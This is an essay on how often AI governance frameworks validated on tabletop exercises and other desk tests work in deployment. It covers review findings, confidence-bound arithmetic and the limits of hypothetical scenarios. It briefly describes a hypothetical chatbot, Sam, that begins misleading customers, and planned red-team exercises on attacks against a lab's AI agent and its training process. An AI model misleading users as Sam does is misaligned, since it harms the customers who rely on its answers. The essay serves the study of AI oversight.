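# How often governance frameworks validated on hypothetical scenarios hold up in deployment

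## What desk validation is, and what holding up means

A governance framework is a written set of roles, procedures and criteria for deciding how an organisation may build, release and supervise a risky system. Companies, public agencies and regulators now write such frameworks for artificial intelligence, and many test them only on paper before relying on them. They apply the framework to an invented case, ask experts to comment on it, or have staff talk through an imaginary crisis. Desk validation is the general name for such tests, which don't use the framework on a live system. The question is how often a framework that passes desk validation works once people depend on it.

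One small, complete example is *Test your scenario* (2026), a guide by Australia's National AI Centre to running three 60-minute tabletop exercises. In these facilitated discussions, participants say what they would do as an invented event unfolds. One scenario is about a recruitment tool that may be discriminating against applicants, and another is about a grant application, drafted with AI, that contains inaccurate citations. The third is about Sam, a chatbot that has made a business more efficient but begins to mislead customers.

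Three to five people take part, including a facilitator, and none needs technical knowledge. They read the Centre's general guidance on AI beforehand but first see the scenario on the day. Introductions and briefing take ten minutes, and first reactions take another ten. The group then spends half an hour on "injects", prepared updates that raise the pressure, and the last ten minutes agreeing what to do. In Sam's case, the group has to work out who answers for the chatbot's statements, how the business would find and help harmed customers, and what controls it has over a tool bought from someone else. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy and who owns it. The group leaves with up to three priority issues and one to three actions for the next few months.

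A good session can reveal that nobody is responsible for Sam, that two managers each thought the other could switch it off, or that customers can complain about the chatbot only to the chatbot itself. These gaps are in the framework as written, so a conversation is enough to find them.

A session that turns up no gaps establishes much less, because nobody has actually opened the complaints queue, called the vendor on a Sunday or looked for the off switch. Noticing the problem may be the hardest part of a real case, and the exercise mostly skips that part because the facilitator tells the group about Sam's errors. The Centre also asks facilitators to use the injects as written, so a team that decides to shut Sam down in the first ten minutes never learns whether that would have worked. Coverage, meaning the share of situations met in deployment that the test represents, is also thin with only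 one scenario. The Centre itself wants participants to understand that the session is "about learning, not assessment".

### Frameworks, safety cases, standards and sandboxes

The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which participants read before the session, is a clear example of a governance framework. Its six practices are to decide who is accountable, plan for impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. These practices include specific duties. For example, a senior leader should be responsible for AI governance, people affected by an AI decision should have a way to challenge it, and there should be points at which staff can pause, override or shut down a system.

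A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This wording is close to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* definition. In offshore oil and gas, for example, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* bar anyone from operating a production installation off Great Britain until the authorities have accepted its safety case, and require the operator to review the case every five years. AI developers have recently adopted the method, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that they have adopted only part of it. In older industries the argument begins with early design and continues until the system is scrapped, whereas the AI versions mostly argue, after development, that a finished model is fit to release.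 Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a badly done safety case that only rubber-stamps a decision.

A risk management standard is a published specification of how an organisation should identify, assess and treat risks. One voluntary example is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023 and is now revising. It groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A standard of this kind describes a process, so two firms can both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

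A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises firms testing new products under adjusted rules. In the best-known example, run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, firms test their products with real customers. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox explainer video transcript* says that a case manager works with each firm on a plan that sets out objectives and success measures, and that the regulator can limit how many customers the firm starts with. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up or join a sandbox for AI. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) names Spain as the most advanced, with a sandbox that opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems. An amending regulation has extended the deadline for member states to 2 August 2027, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into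 force*.

### From paper to live use

Tests of a framework differ mainly in how much of the situation is real. Six forms cover most of the range, and the first three are desk validation.

| Form | People | System | Time pressure | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked scenario | An author; everyone else is imagined | Imagined or reconstructed | None | Imagined |
| Expert review | Real reviewers, who seldom have to run the framework | A description on paper | A deadline for comments | Imagined |
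| Tabletop exercise | Real staff, saying what they would do | Imagined | Mild, with events squeezed into an hour or so | Imagined |
| Operations-based exercise | Real staff doing their tasks; others may play the public | Partly or wholly real | A real clock, an invented event | Mostly imagined |
| Pilot | Real staff and a limited number of real users | Real | Real, with extra supervision | Real, within limits |
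| Monitored general use | Everyone | Real | Real | Real |

A worked scenario is an invented or reconstructed case to which someone applies the framework on paper. In *Scenario 4*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, an agency builds a chatbot to direct people to the right digital service. The team consults no citizens or frontline staff, and the chatbot then fails to recognise diverse accents and gives a vague answer when a user asks why a document is necessary. Whoever writes such a scenario chooses both the fault and when it is discovered. In this one, the problems are discovered only when users try the chatbot in a pilot.

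In expert review, people who did not write the framework read and critique its text. NIST developed its framework this way, with a public request for information, several drafts open to comment, and workshops. Reviewers can spot a vague criterion or a missing role, but they are only reading the instructions, not watching anyone follow them.

Tabletop exercises vary in how much the scenario changes during play. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes a basic version, in which the scenario stays constant, from an advanced one, in which scripted messages change the scenario and players' decisions affect what happens next. Sam's hour-long exercise has the messages, but the players' decisions have little effect on the scenario. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions of a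 more elaborate exercise. They concern FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals use for cyberattacks. The second turn introduced an equally capable competitor with openly available weights, and the government lost the leverage it had held over FlowGPT. Participants discussed, among other things, when such attacks stop being routine and become a national crisis. That question is useful to raise because officials can't apply a framework that tells them to act "in a crisis" until someone has set the threshold.

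In an operations-based exercise, people carry out their tasks, usually in real time and with real equipment, though the amount of equipment depends on the type of exercise. A drill practises a single function, such as an evacuation. In a functional exercise, managers respond in real time, but the organisers usually simulate the movement of people and vehicles. In a full-scale exercise, crews may go to the scene and act as if the incident had happened. Each type takes more planning and training time than the one before, as FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* shows, which is one reason organisations stop at the tabletop.

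A pilot is limited use on real cases before general use. It is the first stage at which people outside the organisation can be harmed, and so the first at which the framework could prevent harm. In monitored general use, the organisation lifts the limits but continues to keep records.

*FEDS* (Venable, Pries-Heje and Baskerville, 2014), a guide to evaluating newly designed information systems and methods, describes more exactly what changes along this range. It calls an evaluation naturalistic when real users work with the real system on real problems, and artificial to the extent that any of the three is unreal. A tabletop exercise is partly artificial because its users are real but its system and problem are invented.

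Artificial evaluation is cheap and precise, and in a laboratory it can isolate a cause, because if nothing else varied, the new design produced the effect. Venable and colleagues call this efficacy. Naturalistic evaluation costs more, and its results are hard to separate from the effects of everything else going on in the organisation, but it is the better test of what they call effectiveness, meaning that the design works in a real situation. Desk validation gives up realism, as a laboratory experiment does, but usually lacks the controlled comparison that makes the loss worthwhile. Four colleagues discussing Sam, for example, have no second group working without a framework to compare themselves with.

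They can judge usability, or how easily people can apply the framework. If the group cannot find the page on suspending a chatbot, or reads it in two different ways, that is evidence of how real readers handle the framework. Effectiveness is a separate property, because a framework can be easy to use and have no effect. From here on, effectiveness means that applying the framework causes the intended result in use, which covers both of the FEDS ideas.

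FEDS also distinguishes formative evaluation, which aims to improve a design, from summative evaluation, which aims to judge it. This distinction is relevant to the Australian exercises. Sam's hour is meant to be formative. An organisation that later tells its board or its regulator that the framework "passed" is treating the hour as summative, and risks a false positive, a finding that a design works when it does not.

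### Three levels of holding up

A framework can hold up in deployment at three levels. The first is uptake, which means people use it as written. The second is operation, which means its procedures work as intended when people use them. The third is outcome, which means harm falls as a result. Venable and colleagues reproduce a similar set of levels for information systems, covering whether the user retrieved the item, whether that completed the task, and whether completing the task was beneficial.

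An invented electricity retailer, for example, has a chatbot and a framework with two rules for governing it. Staff must log every complaint about the chatbot's answers. If five customers report the same wrong answer in a week, a duty manager must suspend the chatbot on that subject within two hours. The retailer runs a tabletop exercise in which the chatbot gives the wrong closing date for a hardship discount, and the participants apply the rules correctly.

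Suppose that six months later the chatbot really does give out a wrong date. Call-centre staff, whose managers measure them on call length, have been logging about one complaint in ten, so the framework has failed at uptake.

Now suppose the retailer had given them the time and the log is complete. The log sorts complaints by type of account, so five reports of the same wrong date look unrelated, and the duty manager never hears of them. The framework passes on uptake, since everyone did what it told them to do, but it fails on operation.

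Suppose, finally, that the retailer had sorted the log properly and the duty manager had suspended the chatbot within the hour. Just as many customers would still have missed the discount if the chatbot had taken the date from a help page that they then read themselves. The framework would have operated correctly without improving the outcome. The tabletop exercise could not have distinguished any of these cases from success, because it included no call targets, log or help page.

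Outcomes can also improve when the framework isn't used. If the vendor replaced the model that month, the wrong answers might stop even though nobody was using the log, and the retailer might credit its framework. Evidence about outcomes therefore needs some comparison with what would have happened without the framework.

That comparison is hard to make, and the evidence for AI frameworks tends to fall short of it. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST left measuring "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems" to its future work. Most of the benefits it told users to expect are better processes, clearer documentation, greater awareness and a stronger culture. An organisation could gain all of these without knowing whether its systems harm fewer people.

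### Why "how often" needs a denominator

The rate is the fraction of frameworks that held up, out of all those that passed a desk test and then went into use. Calculating it requires that total as well as the number of failures. Suppose there are twelve well-documented cases of frameworks that passed a desk test and later failed, and no others failed. If fifteen frameworks had passed and gone into use, only one in five held up. If 1,500 had, more than 99 per cent did.

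Collections of known failures don't show how often failures occur. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1193* describes a case similar to the Australian grant scenario. Academics reportedly found fabricated references and a misattributed legal quotation in a $439,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte had prepared for an Australian government department. Deloitte later acknowledged limited use of generative AI and issued a corrected version. The case is a good reason to take the scenario seriously, but a tally of such cases leaves out AI-assisted reports that were accurate and those with false references that nobody checked.

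This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases studied differ from the rest, and it can bias the estimate in either direction. Frameworks look better than they are when failures go unnoticed, and worse when successes go unrecorded. For example, a reviewer who catches a false citation before publication leaves no incident to record.

The denominator also depends on what one counts. A framework that handled nine incidents properly and mishandled the tenth has failed if the unit is the framework, but has a 90 per cent success rate if the unit is the incident. A year in which the retailer's chatbot never gives a wrong answer shouldn't count as a success for the suspension rule, because the rule had no chance to fail. For uptake, the right denominator is every organisation that adopted the framework. For operation, it is every occasion that called for the procedure, including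 the ones that people missed.

No one has counted how many AI governance frameworks were validated on hypothetical scenarios and then deployed, so we can't calculate how often they hold up. Emergency planners and bank supervisors come closer to having such a count, because they test plans, record the results, and sometimes face the event they planned for.

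## What reviews found about how AI governance frameworks are validated

Reviewers have mostly counted how many AI governance tools anyone tested, which is easier than counting how many worked. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined 226 tools for responsible AI, such as checklists, documentation templates and software for detecting bias. They found some evidence of validation for 82 of them (36.3 per cent). The paper lists the remainder as 151 tools (63.7 per cent), but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches the percentage.

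To find the tools, they combined search terms such as "AI governance", "AI assurance" and "responsible AI auditing", and took the top 100 results for each combination from Scopus and Google Scholar. Removing duplicates left 1,313 papers. Some were about using AI to audit company accounts rather than about auditing AI, and dropping papers of that kind left 416. They also checked the tools listed in five earlier reviews. They kept only tools that had a concrete method, such as code or a questionnaire, and made clear who should use them or which stage of an AI system's life they addressed.

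A tool could count as validated on the basis of a pilot, a report of real use or a hypothetical case study. Applying a checklist on paper to an invented hospital would count the same as using it in a real hospital for a year. Kuehnert and colleagues give examples of each method but no totals, so we don't know how many of the 82 validated tools had been tried only on invented cases. At most, 36.3 per cent of all the tools reviewed came with documented evidence from real use. The count covers only what a tool's own documentation mentions, so outside researchers may have tested some of the others later.

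Model Cards, one of the 82, show what a hypothetical case can miss. They are a template for summarising what an AI model is for and how well it performs, and their creators validated them with two hypothetical case studies. Later research, cited by Kuehnert and colleagues, found that the template's emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms, which may matter more to the affected communities that Model Cards are meant to serve.

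The 36.3 per cent figure also doesn't apply to governance frameworks, because the review covers tools and classes frameworks separately as more abstract guidance. The distinction isn't always clear, since its tools include an "Accountability Framework" from the US Government Accountability Office. A written framework typically contains several tools, plus the rules that connect them, such as who reads a checklist and who can stop a release based on it. Testing each tool separately doesn't test those rules. The electricity retailer's complaint log and off switch could each pass its own test, and the framework would still fail because the log never alerted the duty manager.

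The share of whole frameworks that have been validated is probably lower. Testing a tool's code counted as validation, and 78 per cent of the validated tools address developers' work, but a framework made up of roles and procedures has no code to test. This is a guess, and frameworks may equally attract more expert review than software does.

### What the tests measured

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, had already looked at a smaller set in more depth. They searched in late 2022, listed 243 tools and excluded 98, including 17 high-level frameworks. They chose 27 of the remaining 145 tools, and 37 publications described those 27. They chose for variety, not at random, so a proportion of their sample can't be treated as a rate for the field.

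Most of the evaluations were qualitative usability studies in which a few people tried the tool in a laboratory and talked about it. Only four of the 37 publications directly discuss effectiveness, and they barely cover deployment. Two report the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops. A third attributes a workshop guide's societal impact to its effectiveness in getting people to explore ethical questions. The fourth notes only that user-focused measures capture part of what makes a project succeed.

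Many evaluators called their tests "realistic" or "real world", but the tests often used a mock task with a familiar public dataset, such as US census records from 1994. Participants often came from the evaluators' own networks, and sometimes from their own company or from computer science courses. In one study, participants played the decision-maker for a team and read a notebook of analysis supposedly prepared by a colleague. The test left out real colleagues, who might disagree or report to a different manager. Berman and colleagues point out that someone may find a tool easy to use in such a test and then fail to get a manager's support for using it at work.

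Usability can even conflict with effectiveness, since a tool might fit perfectly into existing work because it changes nothing. Designers want tools that busy staff can adopt without changing how they work, but the tools are needed because the usual way of working isn't good enough.

Berman and colleagues tried to include widely adopted tools in their sample, but they found no evidence of use for seven of the 27. Their standard was generous, since more than 20 citations or more than 40 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub counted as evidence of use.

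The two reviews don't form a trend, because one counted whether any validation existed and the other examined what evaluators did.

### Three proposals from 2026

Three recent proposals illustrate current practice, though they are not a representative sample. Stanfield's *Evaluating Control-Based AI Governance in Cybersecurity GRC Programs* offers 16 controls for corporate security and compliance departments. One requires a risk assessment before deployment, and another covers the disposal of retired models. Each control corresponds to one of the four functions in NIST's AI framework and to part of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls.

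Ten practitioners read a table of the controls and answered five open questions in writing. Nine agreed that the controls match NIST's four functions, and eight thought that organisations already following NIST standards could adopt them, but three of the ten had little or no familiarity with the NIST AI framework. Stanfield, who designed the controls, was also the main analyst of the answers and acknowledges the risk of bias. Nobody has deployed the framework, and Stanfield does not claim to evaluate whether it works in operation.

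So nine out of ten measures agreement that one document is consistent with another. By the criteria of the FEDS guide, the review was mostly artificial, because the experts had no live system or real problem to work on, although Stanfield cites the guide in calling this kind of expert review "naturalistic". The experts' criticisms are more informative than their approval. Five said that unclear ownership of AI risk among legal, compliance, security and data science staff would be an obstacle. Although the panel had largely endorsed the framework, one expert warned that without explicit organisational arrangements "integration stalls at the policy layer and never reaches operational practice".

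Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, plans a more demanding test. Under the framework, analysts group posts, accounts and websites that seem to belong to one online manipulation campaign, so that they can respond before they know who is behind it. In the proposed tabletop exercise, an institution publishes an ambiguous statement, and participants watch an attack on it develop through staged updates. The exercise would compare judging each incident separately, trying to identify the culprit first, and using the framework. Evaluators would look at how quickly participants recognise the campaign, how well their confidence fits the evidence, and how often they blame someone prematurely.

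This design has the comparison that most desk validation lacks. The organisers also know the truth because the cases are invented, whereas in a real campaign nobody may ever find out whether an accusation was premature.

The choice of scenario could still determine the result, because the planned updates follow nearly the same sequence as an example Scala wrote to show what the new method catches and the other two miss. The paper also lists harder cases, such as a financial panic that spreads without any manipulator. Including them would make the exercise more likely to expose failures in the method. Scala has not yet reported results from any exercise.

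Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from bank regulation to design a warning system for AI that laboratories use internally. Staff and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to specialist teams with response plans already prepared. Riskier systems would also face stricter controls, which would depend on three scores. One of these adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to break a model:

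CRTH = Σ hᵢ · ιᵢ · αᵢ

Here h is the hours a tester spent, ι weights the tester's independence and α weights the tester's access to the model. If the tester is fully independent, 100 hours count as 100 when the tester can examine the model's internals, but as 20 when the tester can only send it queries. Mehta describes the access weights as illustrative placeholders.

The validation plan is a series of exercises in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends, but Mehta has not run any of them. Scenarios include an insider attack on a laboratory's internal AI agent and a compromise of the process that trains its models. Organisers would measure how long it takes to assess a report, whether defenders adopt the recommended fixes, how long the compromise lasts and how good the disclosure is. They would later compare these results with the response under existing arrangements. The plan would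 go further than a tabletop exercise if participants carried out their tasks.

Mehta raises the objection that bank-style ratios could bring "the appearance of rigour" to AI and so provide false assurance. The reply is that the exercises can calibrate the scores or prove them wrong. That seems only half right, because timing a response tests the reporting system but can't show whether 20 is the right credit for 100 hours of restricted testing. Someone would have to compare the scores of many models with what later went wrong to find that out.

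| Proposal and test | Uptake | Operation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanfield: review by ten experts, completed | Opinions about what would obstruct adoption | Gaps in the text; nobody carried out a procedure | No evidence |
| Scala: tabletop comparison, planned | Whether analysts can follow the method when asked to | Whether it leads to better decisions than two alternatives in invented campaigns | No evidence |
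| Mehta: red-team and blue-team exercises, planned | Little, because the design assumes that major laboratories comply | Whether reports lead to a fast response in a staged incident | A simulated proxy, such as how long a compromise lasts |

### The "near-zero correlation"

Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, make a much stronger claim about outcomes. After reviewing 130 studies, they write that "forensic analysis shows near-zero correlation" between objective safety outcomes and governance paperwork, such as model cards and records of committee meetings. They name the NIST framework and two international standards as examples of this approach. This finding would be the most direct evidence available on whether such frameworks reduce harm.

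Calculating a correlation requires a measure of paperwork and a measure of safety for each organisation or system. Amin and colleagues give no coefficient, name no variables and don't say how many organisations or systems they compared. They describe using thematic coding, which sorts the findings of studies into themes. This can show that few studies measured harm, but it doesn't produce a correlation. In their summary table, they rate the evidence on documentation and impact assessments as high for process and weak for outcomes. Weak evidence means that we don't know whether the paperwork helps, whereas a near-zero correlation would mean that someone had checked and found no relationship. The table supports only the first conclusion, which also fits what Berman and colleagues found.

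The search figures also conflict, with 4,286 records from five databases reported in the text but a total of 589 in the table of the same searches. This makes it hard to tell how much literature the review covered.

The paper also proposes its own framework, which scores a model out of 100 before release. In an example audit card, scores of 82, 88 and 79 in three areas, weighted 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, give a total of 83.2 against a pass mark of 80. Any breach of a critical safety limit would reduce the total to zero. The example shows how the score is calculated, but it can't show that models scoring above 80 cause less harm than those scoring below it.

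### The case for testing on paper

So much validation happens at a desk for good reasons. Berman and colleagues observe that the team that built a tool often evaluates it too, on the same tight budget, and that practitioners are hard to recruit and observe. Kuehnert and colleagues add that members of the public may need to be paid to take part in an audit. The Australian chatbot exercise, by contrast, takes at most five hours of people's time, excluding preparation.

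Field evidence is also slow to arrive. If the electricity retailer needs its suspension rule twice a year, observing ten uses will take five years, and by then the retailer may have replaced both the chatbot and the rule. Berman and colleagues recognise this difficulty, since controlled experiments usually assume that the thing under test stays the same, but they don't accept it as a reason to give up. Education researchers still run trials even though schools change policies, teachers strike and pupils switch classes mid-study. The US Department of Education maintains a clearinghouse that assesses the quality of their evidence.

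Early criticism is valuable because a framework is easier to change before it is in use. Five of Stanfield's experts noticed that the framework checks for bias during development but not after deployment, when it can also appear. Fixing this now means adding a row to a table, but after a rollout it might mean new software and retraining staff in several departments. Berman and colleagues also cite an argument from human-computer interaction research that an early sketch should not be evaluated as if it were a working prototype. They warn that focusing too narrowly on evaluation could suppress new ideas.

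The ethical argument is that trying an untested control on real people could harm them. A badly drafted suspension rule could shut down the retailer's chatbot during a storm, just when customers need it to report power cuts. It is better to find that mistake by discussing a hypothetical scenario. Using a comparison group would also require the retailer to withhold a possible safeguard from some customers. No one could responsibly arrange a real test for the worst events, such as the theft of a dangerous model.

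This is a strong argument for starting on paper, but a weaker one for stopping there. If the retailer is going to launch the chatbot anyway, its customers will depend on an untested control whether or not anyone calls the launch a trial. A pilot with a few hundred customers and good records would expose fewer of them to a bad rule than a full launch, and the retailer would learn whether the rule worked.

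## What passing a hypothetical scenario can and cannot show

Suppose the electricity retailer decides against a pilot and instead has its staff test the chatbot framework on twenty tabletop scenarios, and the framework passes them all. The retailer and its numbers are imaginary, but the standard arithmetic for a record with no failures limits how much the retailer can conclude.

### Twenty passes out of twenty

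The kindest assumption is that the twenty scenarios are independent random draws from the situations the framework will meet in use. If it would fail in 5 per cent of those situations, it has a 0.95 chance of passing each draw and a 0.95²⁰ chance, about 36 per cent, of passing all twenty. So a clean record doesn't rule out a 5 per cent failure rate. At a failure rate of 14 per cent, twenty straight passes would happen only about one time in twenty, and statisticians conventionally draw the line there. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p after n passes and no failures, they set the chance of a clean record to 0.05:

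(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a framework passes all n scenarios in a test, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate in scenarios of that kind is roughly 3/n. For twenty passes, this gives 15 per cent, close to the exact figure of 14. For three passes, one for each of the Australian exercises, the exact bound is 63 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 299 passes without a failure.

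In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the shortcut to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They used published series of appendix and gall bladder removals in which no major blood-vessel injury had led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

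Those surgeons were operating on real patients, but someone chose the retailer's scenarios rather than sampling them from real conditions, probably because they were easy to imagine and worth an hour's discussion. The scenarios may also not be independent, since twenty versions of the wrong closing date are closer to one test than to twenty.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists three conditions for using tests to put a limit on a system's failure rate: the tests must come in the same proportions as real demands, the runs must be independent, and there must be a reliable way to detect a failure. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, testers put the computer system that shuts down the reactor through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.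 Failures were easy to recognise because every simulated emergency should have shut the reactor down. In a tabletop exercise, somebody has to judge whether the group's answer was good enough.

The error can go in either direction. Scenario writers often pick events harsher than those in an ordinary week, so the framework may do better in use than in the exercises. But the retailer can claim the 14 per cent bound only if its scenarios resemble a random sample, and it has no reason to think they do.

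### Situations nobody wrote a scenario for

Suppose the scenarios represent 60 per cent of the situations the framework will meet, and are as good as a random sample of them. Twenty passes then support a success rate of at least 86 per cent in those situations. The retailer knows nothing about the other 40 per cent, where the framework might always fail. The record therefore supports an overall success rate of only 0.6 × 0.86, or about 52 per cent, though the true rate may be much higher. More scenarios of the same sort would barely help, since even 2,000 passes would raise the supported rate to just under 60 per cent.

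A small gap can matter almost as much if conditions change. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, of which the rarest gets six tests. If real demands come in the same proportions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the rarest kind makes up about 10 per cent of real demands instead of 0.2 per cent, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000, although the system and its test results are the same. A new tariff could have this effect for the retailer if a question that customers hardly ever asked grew to a tenth of the chatbot's traffic.

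The retailer can't look up its coverage, and people are poor at estimating it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students studied a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated each one's share of the failures. Those who saw the full diagram put 7.8 per cent under "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Their figure for "other" should have been six times as high, at 46.8 per cent, but it was only about twice as high. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. Experts who review a list of scenarios may have similar trouble noticing what is missing.

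### How far a pass should move belief

A pass also means little if a bad framework would have passed too. That can easily happen in a tabletop exercise, because the participants are usually sensible enough to improvise a decent answer without any framework.

Suppose a working framework passes a certain scenario 95 per cent of the time and a defective one passes it 70 per cent of the time. If we initially give the framework a 50 per cent chance of working, a pass should raise our estimate to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58 per cent. Passing a harder scenario, which 80 per cent of working frameworks and 20 per cent of defective ones pass, would instead raise it from 50 to 80 per cent. These pass rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI governance frameworks.

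| Scenario | Working frameworks that pass | Defective frameworks that pass | Belief that it works, after a pass | Belief that it works, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Harder | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is about 1.36 for the easy scenario and 4 for the harder one. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use the logarithm of such a ratio to judge how well evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one. Designers can raise the ratio, for example by having outsiders write the scenarios, but one in five working frameworks fails the harder scenario in the table.

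Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent passes on easy scenarios, each multiplying the odds by 1.36, raise belief from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent. This depends heavily on the passes being independent, and even people who work separately can make the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide when to launch an interceptor missile, working from the same specification and under instructions not to discuss it with the others. Every program passed 200 random test cases before the experimenters ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

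If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, given how often each failed individually. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together. For instance, three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, and more than one student overlooked the same one.

The experiment was about small programs, so the tenfold figure doesn't carry over to governance scenarios. The retailer's position is probably worse, though, because the same few people wrote both the framework and the scenarios. If they didn't think of something when writing one, they are likely to leave it out of the other.

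Suppose, in a variation on the easy test, that half of all defective frameworks have a flaw their authors can't see. These pass the authors' scenarios 95 per cent of the time, just as working frameworks do. The other half pass 45 per cent of the time, so the average for defective frameworks is still 70 per cent. Ten passes rule out nearly all the frameworks with visible flaws but can't separate those with hidden flaws from working ones. Belief that the framework works therefore rises to 67 per cent instead of 95, and passing another hundred scenarios by the same authors would leave it at 67.

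### What paper leaves out

Even if the scenarios were a perfect sample of events, they would only test what people say they would do. Participants in a tabletop exercise have an hour to discuss one problem, but the duty manager at the retailer might have forty alerts on the night of a storm, and the one about the chatbot might look the least urgent.

Delay can keep the suspension rule from being triggered even if nobody makes a mistake. Customers may discover the wrong closing date only when their bills arrive, and five complaints spread over a month would not meet the threshold of five in a week. Call-centre staff also get less information than the exercise supplies, perhaps only a customer's report that she read something different on the website.

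Hypothetical scenarios also leave out incentives. A manager loses nothing by suspending an imaginary chatbot, but if her bonus depends on how many calls the real one saves, she has a reason to wait for a sixth complaint before suspending it.

The people a framework governs can also adapt to it. A team that dislikes suspensions might log complaints as billing queries to keep the count under five. An AI laboratory could raise its testing-hours score under Mehta's proposal by paying for more hours of easy testing. A scenario written before the rule exists can hardly include the tricks people will invent to get around it.

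Finally, a vendor may replace the model behind the chatbot several times a year. Each replacement may fail in new ways, and the twenty passes show only how staff would have handled the old model.

These omissions affect every tabletop scenario in much the same way, so running more scenarios wouldn't average them out.

### Finding faults and estimating rates

Tabletop exercises use scenarios to find faults, and the National AI Centre tells participants this. People who run the exercises could fairly object that they never meant to estimate a failure rate.

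Software engineers have long distinguished testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call these debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, the tester tries to make the program fail, for instance by using extreme inputs. In operational testing, the tester runs the program on the mix of inputs it will receive in use and observes whether it fails. Only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of the program's reliability.

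The objection is right about failures. In the table above, passing the easy scenario raises the probability that the framework works only from 50 to 58 per cent, but failing it lowers that probability from 50 to 14 per cent, because a working framework seldom fails such a test. Often the probabilities aren't needed. If the group discovers that no one at the retailer has the authority to switch off the chatbot, that is a fault whether the scenario was typical or bizarre.

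Using simple mathematical models, Frankl and colleagues show that the testing method that finds the most failures does not always produce the most reliable program, because it may find problems that hardly ever occur in use. A retailer, for example, could spend its hour on a scenario about a faked video of its chief executive and never get to the more common problems in its complaint log.

Fixing a fault also restarts the count of passes. Bishop and Povyakalo note that when a nuclear protection system fails a test, engineers have to correct the software and retest it from scratch. If the retailer rewrites its rule after the twelfth scenario and passes the last eight, the new rule has only eight passes, and even on the most favourable assumption its failure rate could be as high as 31 per cent. Telling the board that the framework "now passes all twenty scenarios" would be misleading unless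 someone had rerun the first twelve. Even a rerun would be weaker evidence than fresh scenarios, because the people who rewrote the rule already know the answers.

### Putting a number on confidence

Safety engineers face a similar problem when they decide whether a whole safety case is convincing enough. Some have proposed methods in which an assessor scores each piece of evidence and a formula combines the scores into a level of confidence that the system is safe. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report also published as a journal article in 2017, examined twelve such methods from fifteen papers.

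Most of the proposers had supported their method with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, which is much the same evidence as a framework passing its authors' scenario. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could and then altered them. They found counterexamples, or cases with an implausible result, for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could replicate, and the third had an example that didn't suit the exercise.

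One counterexample concerned a system with 21 hazards. The evidence on one hazard was strongly unfavourable, but good evidence on the others outweighed it. The method gave the safety claim a score of 0.765 and rated the argument acceptable. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled nineteen of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.079 and the argument became unacceptable, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

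In another counterexample, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered the calculated confidence in safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. An assessor using that method could have almost no confidence that the list was complete and still conclude that the system was probably safe.

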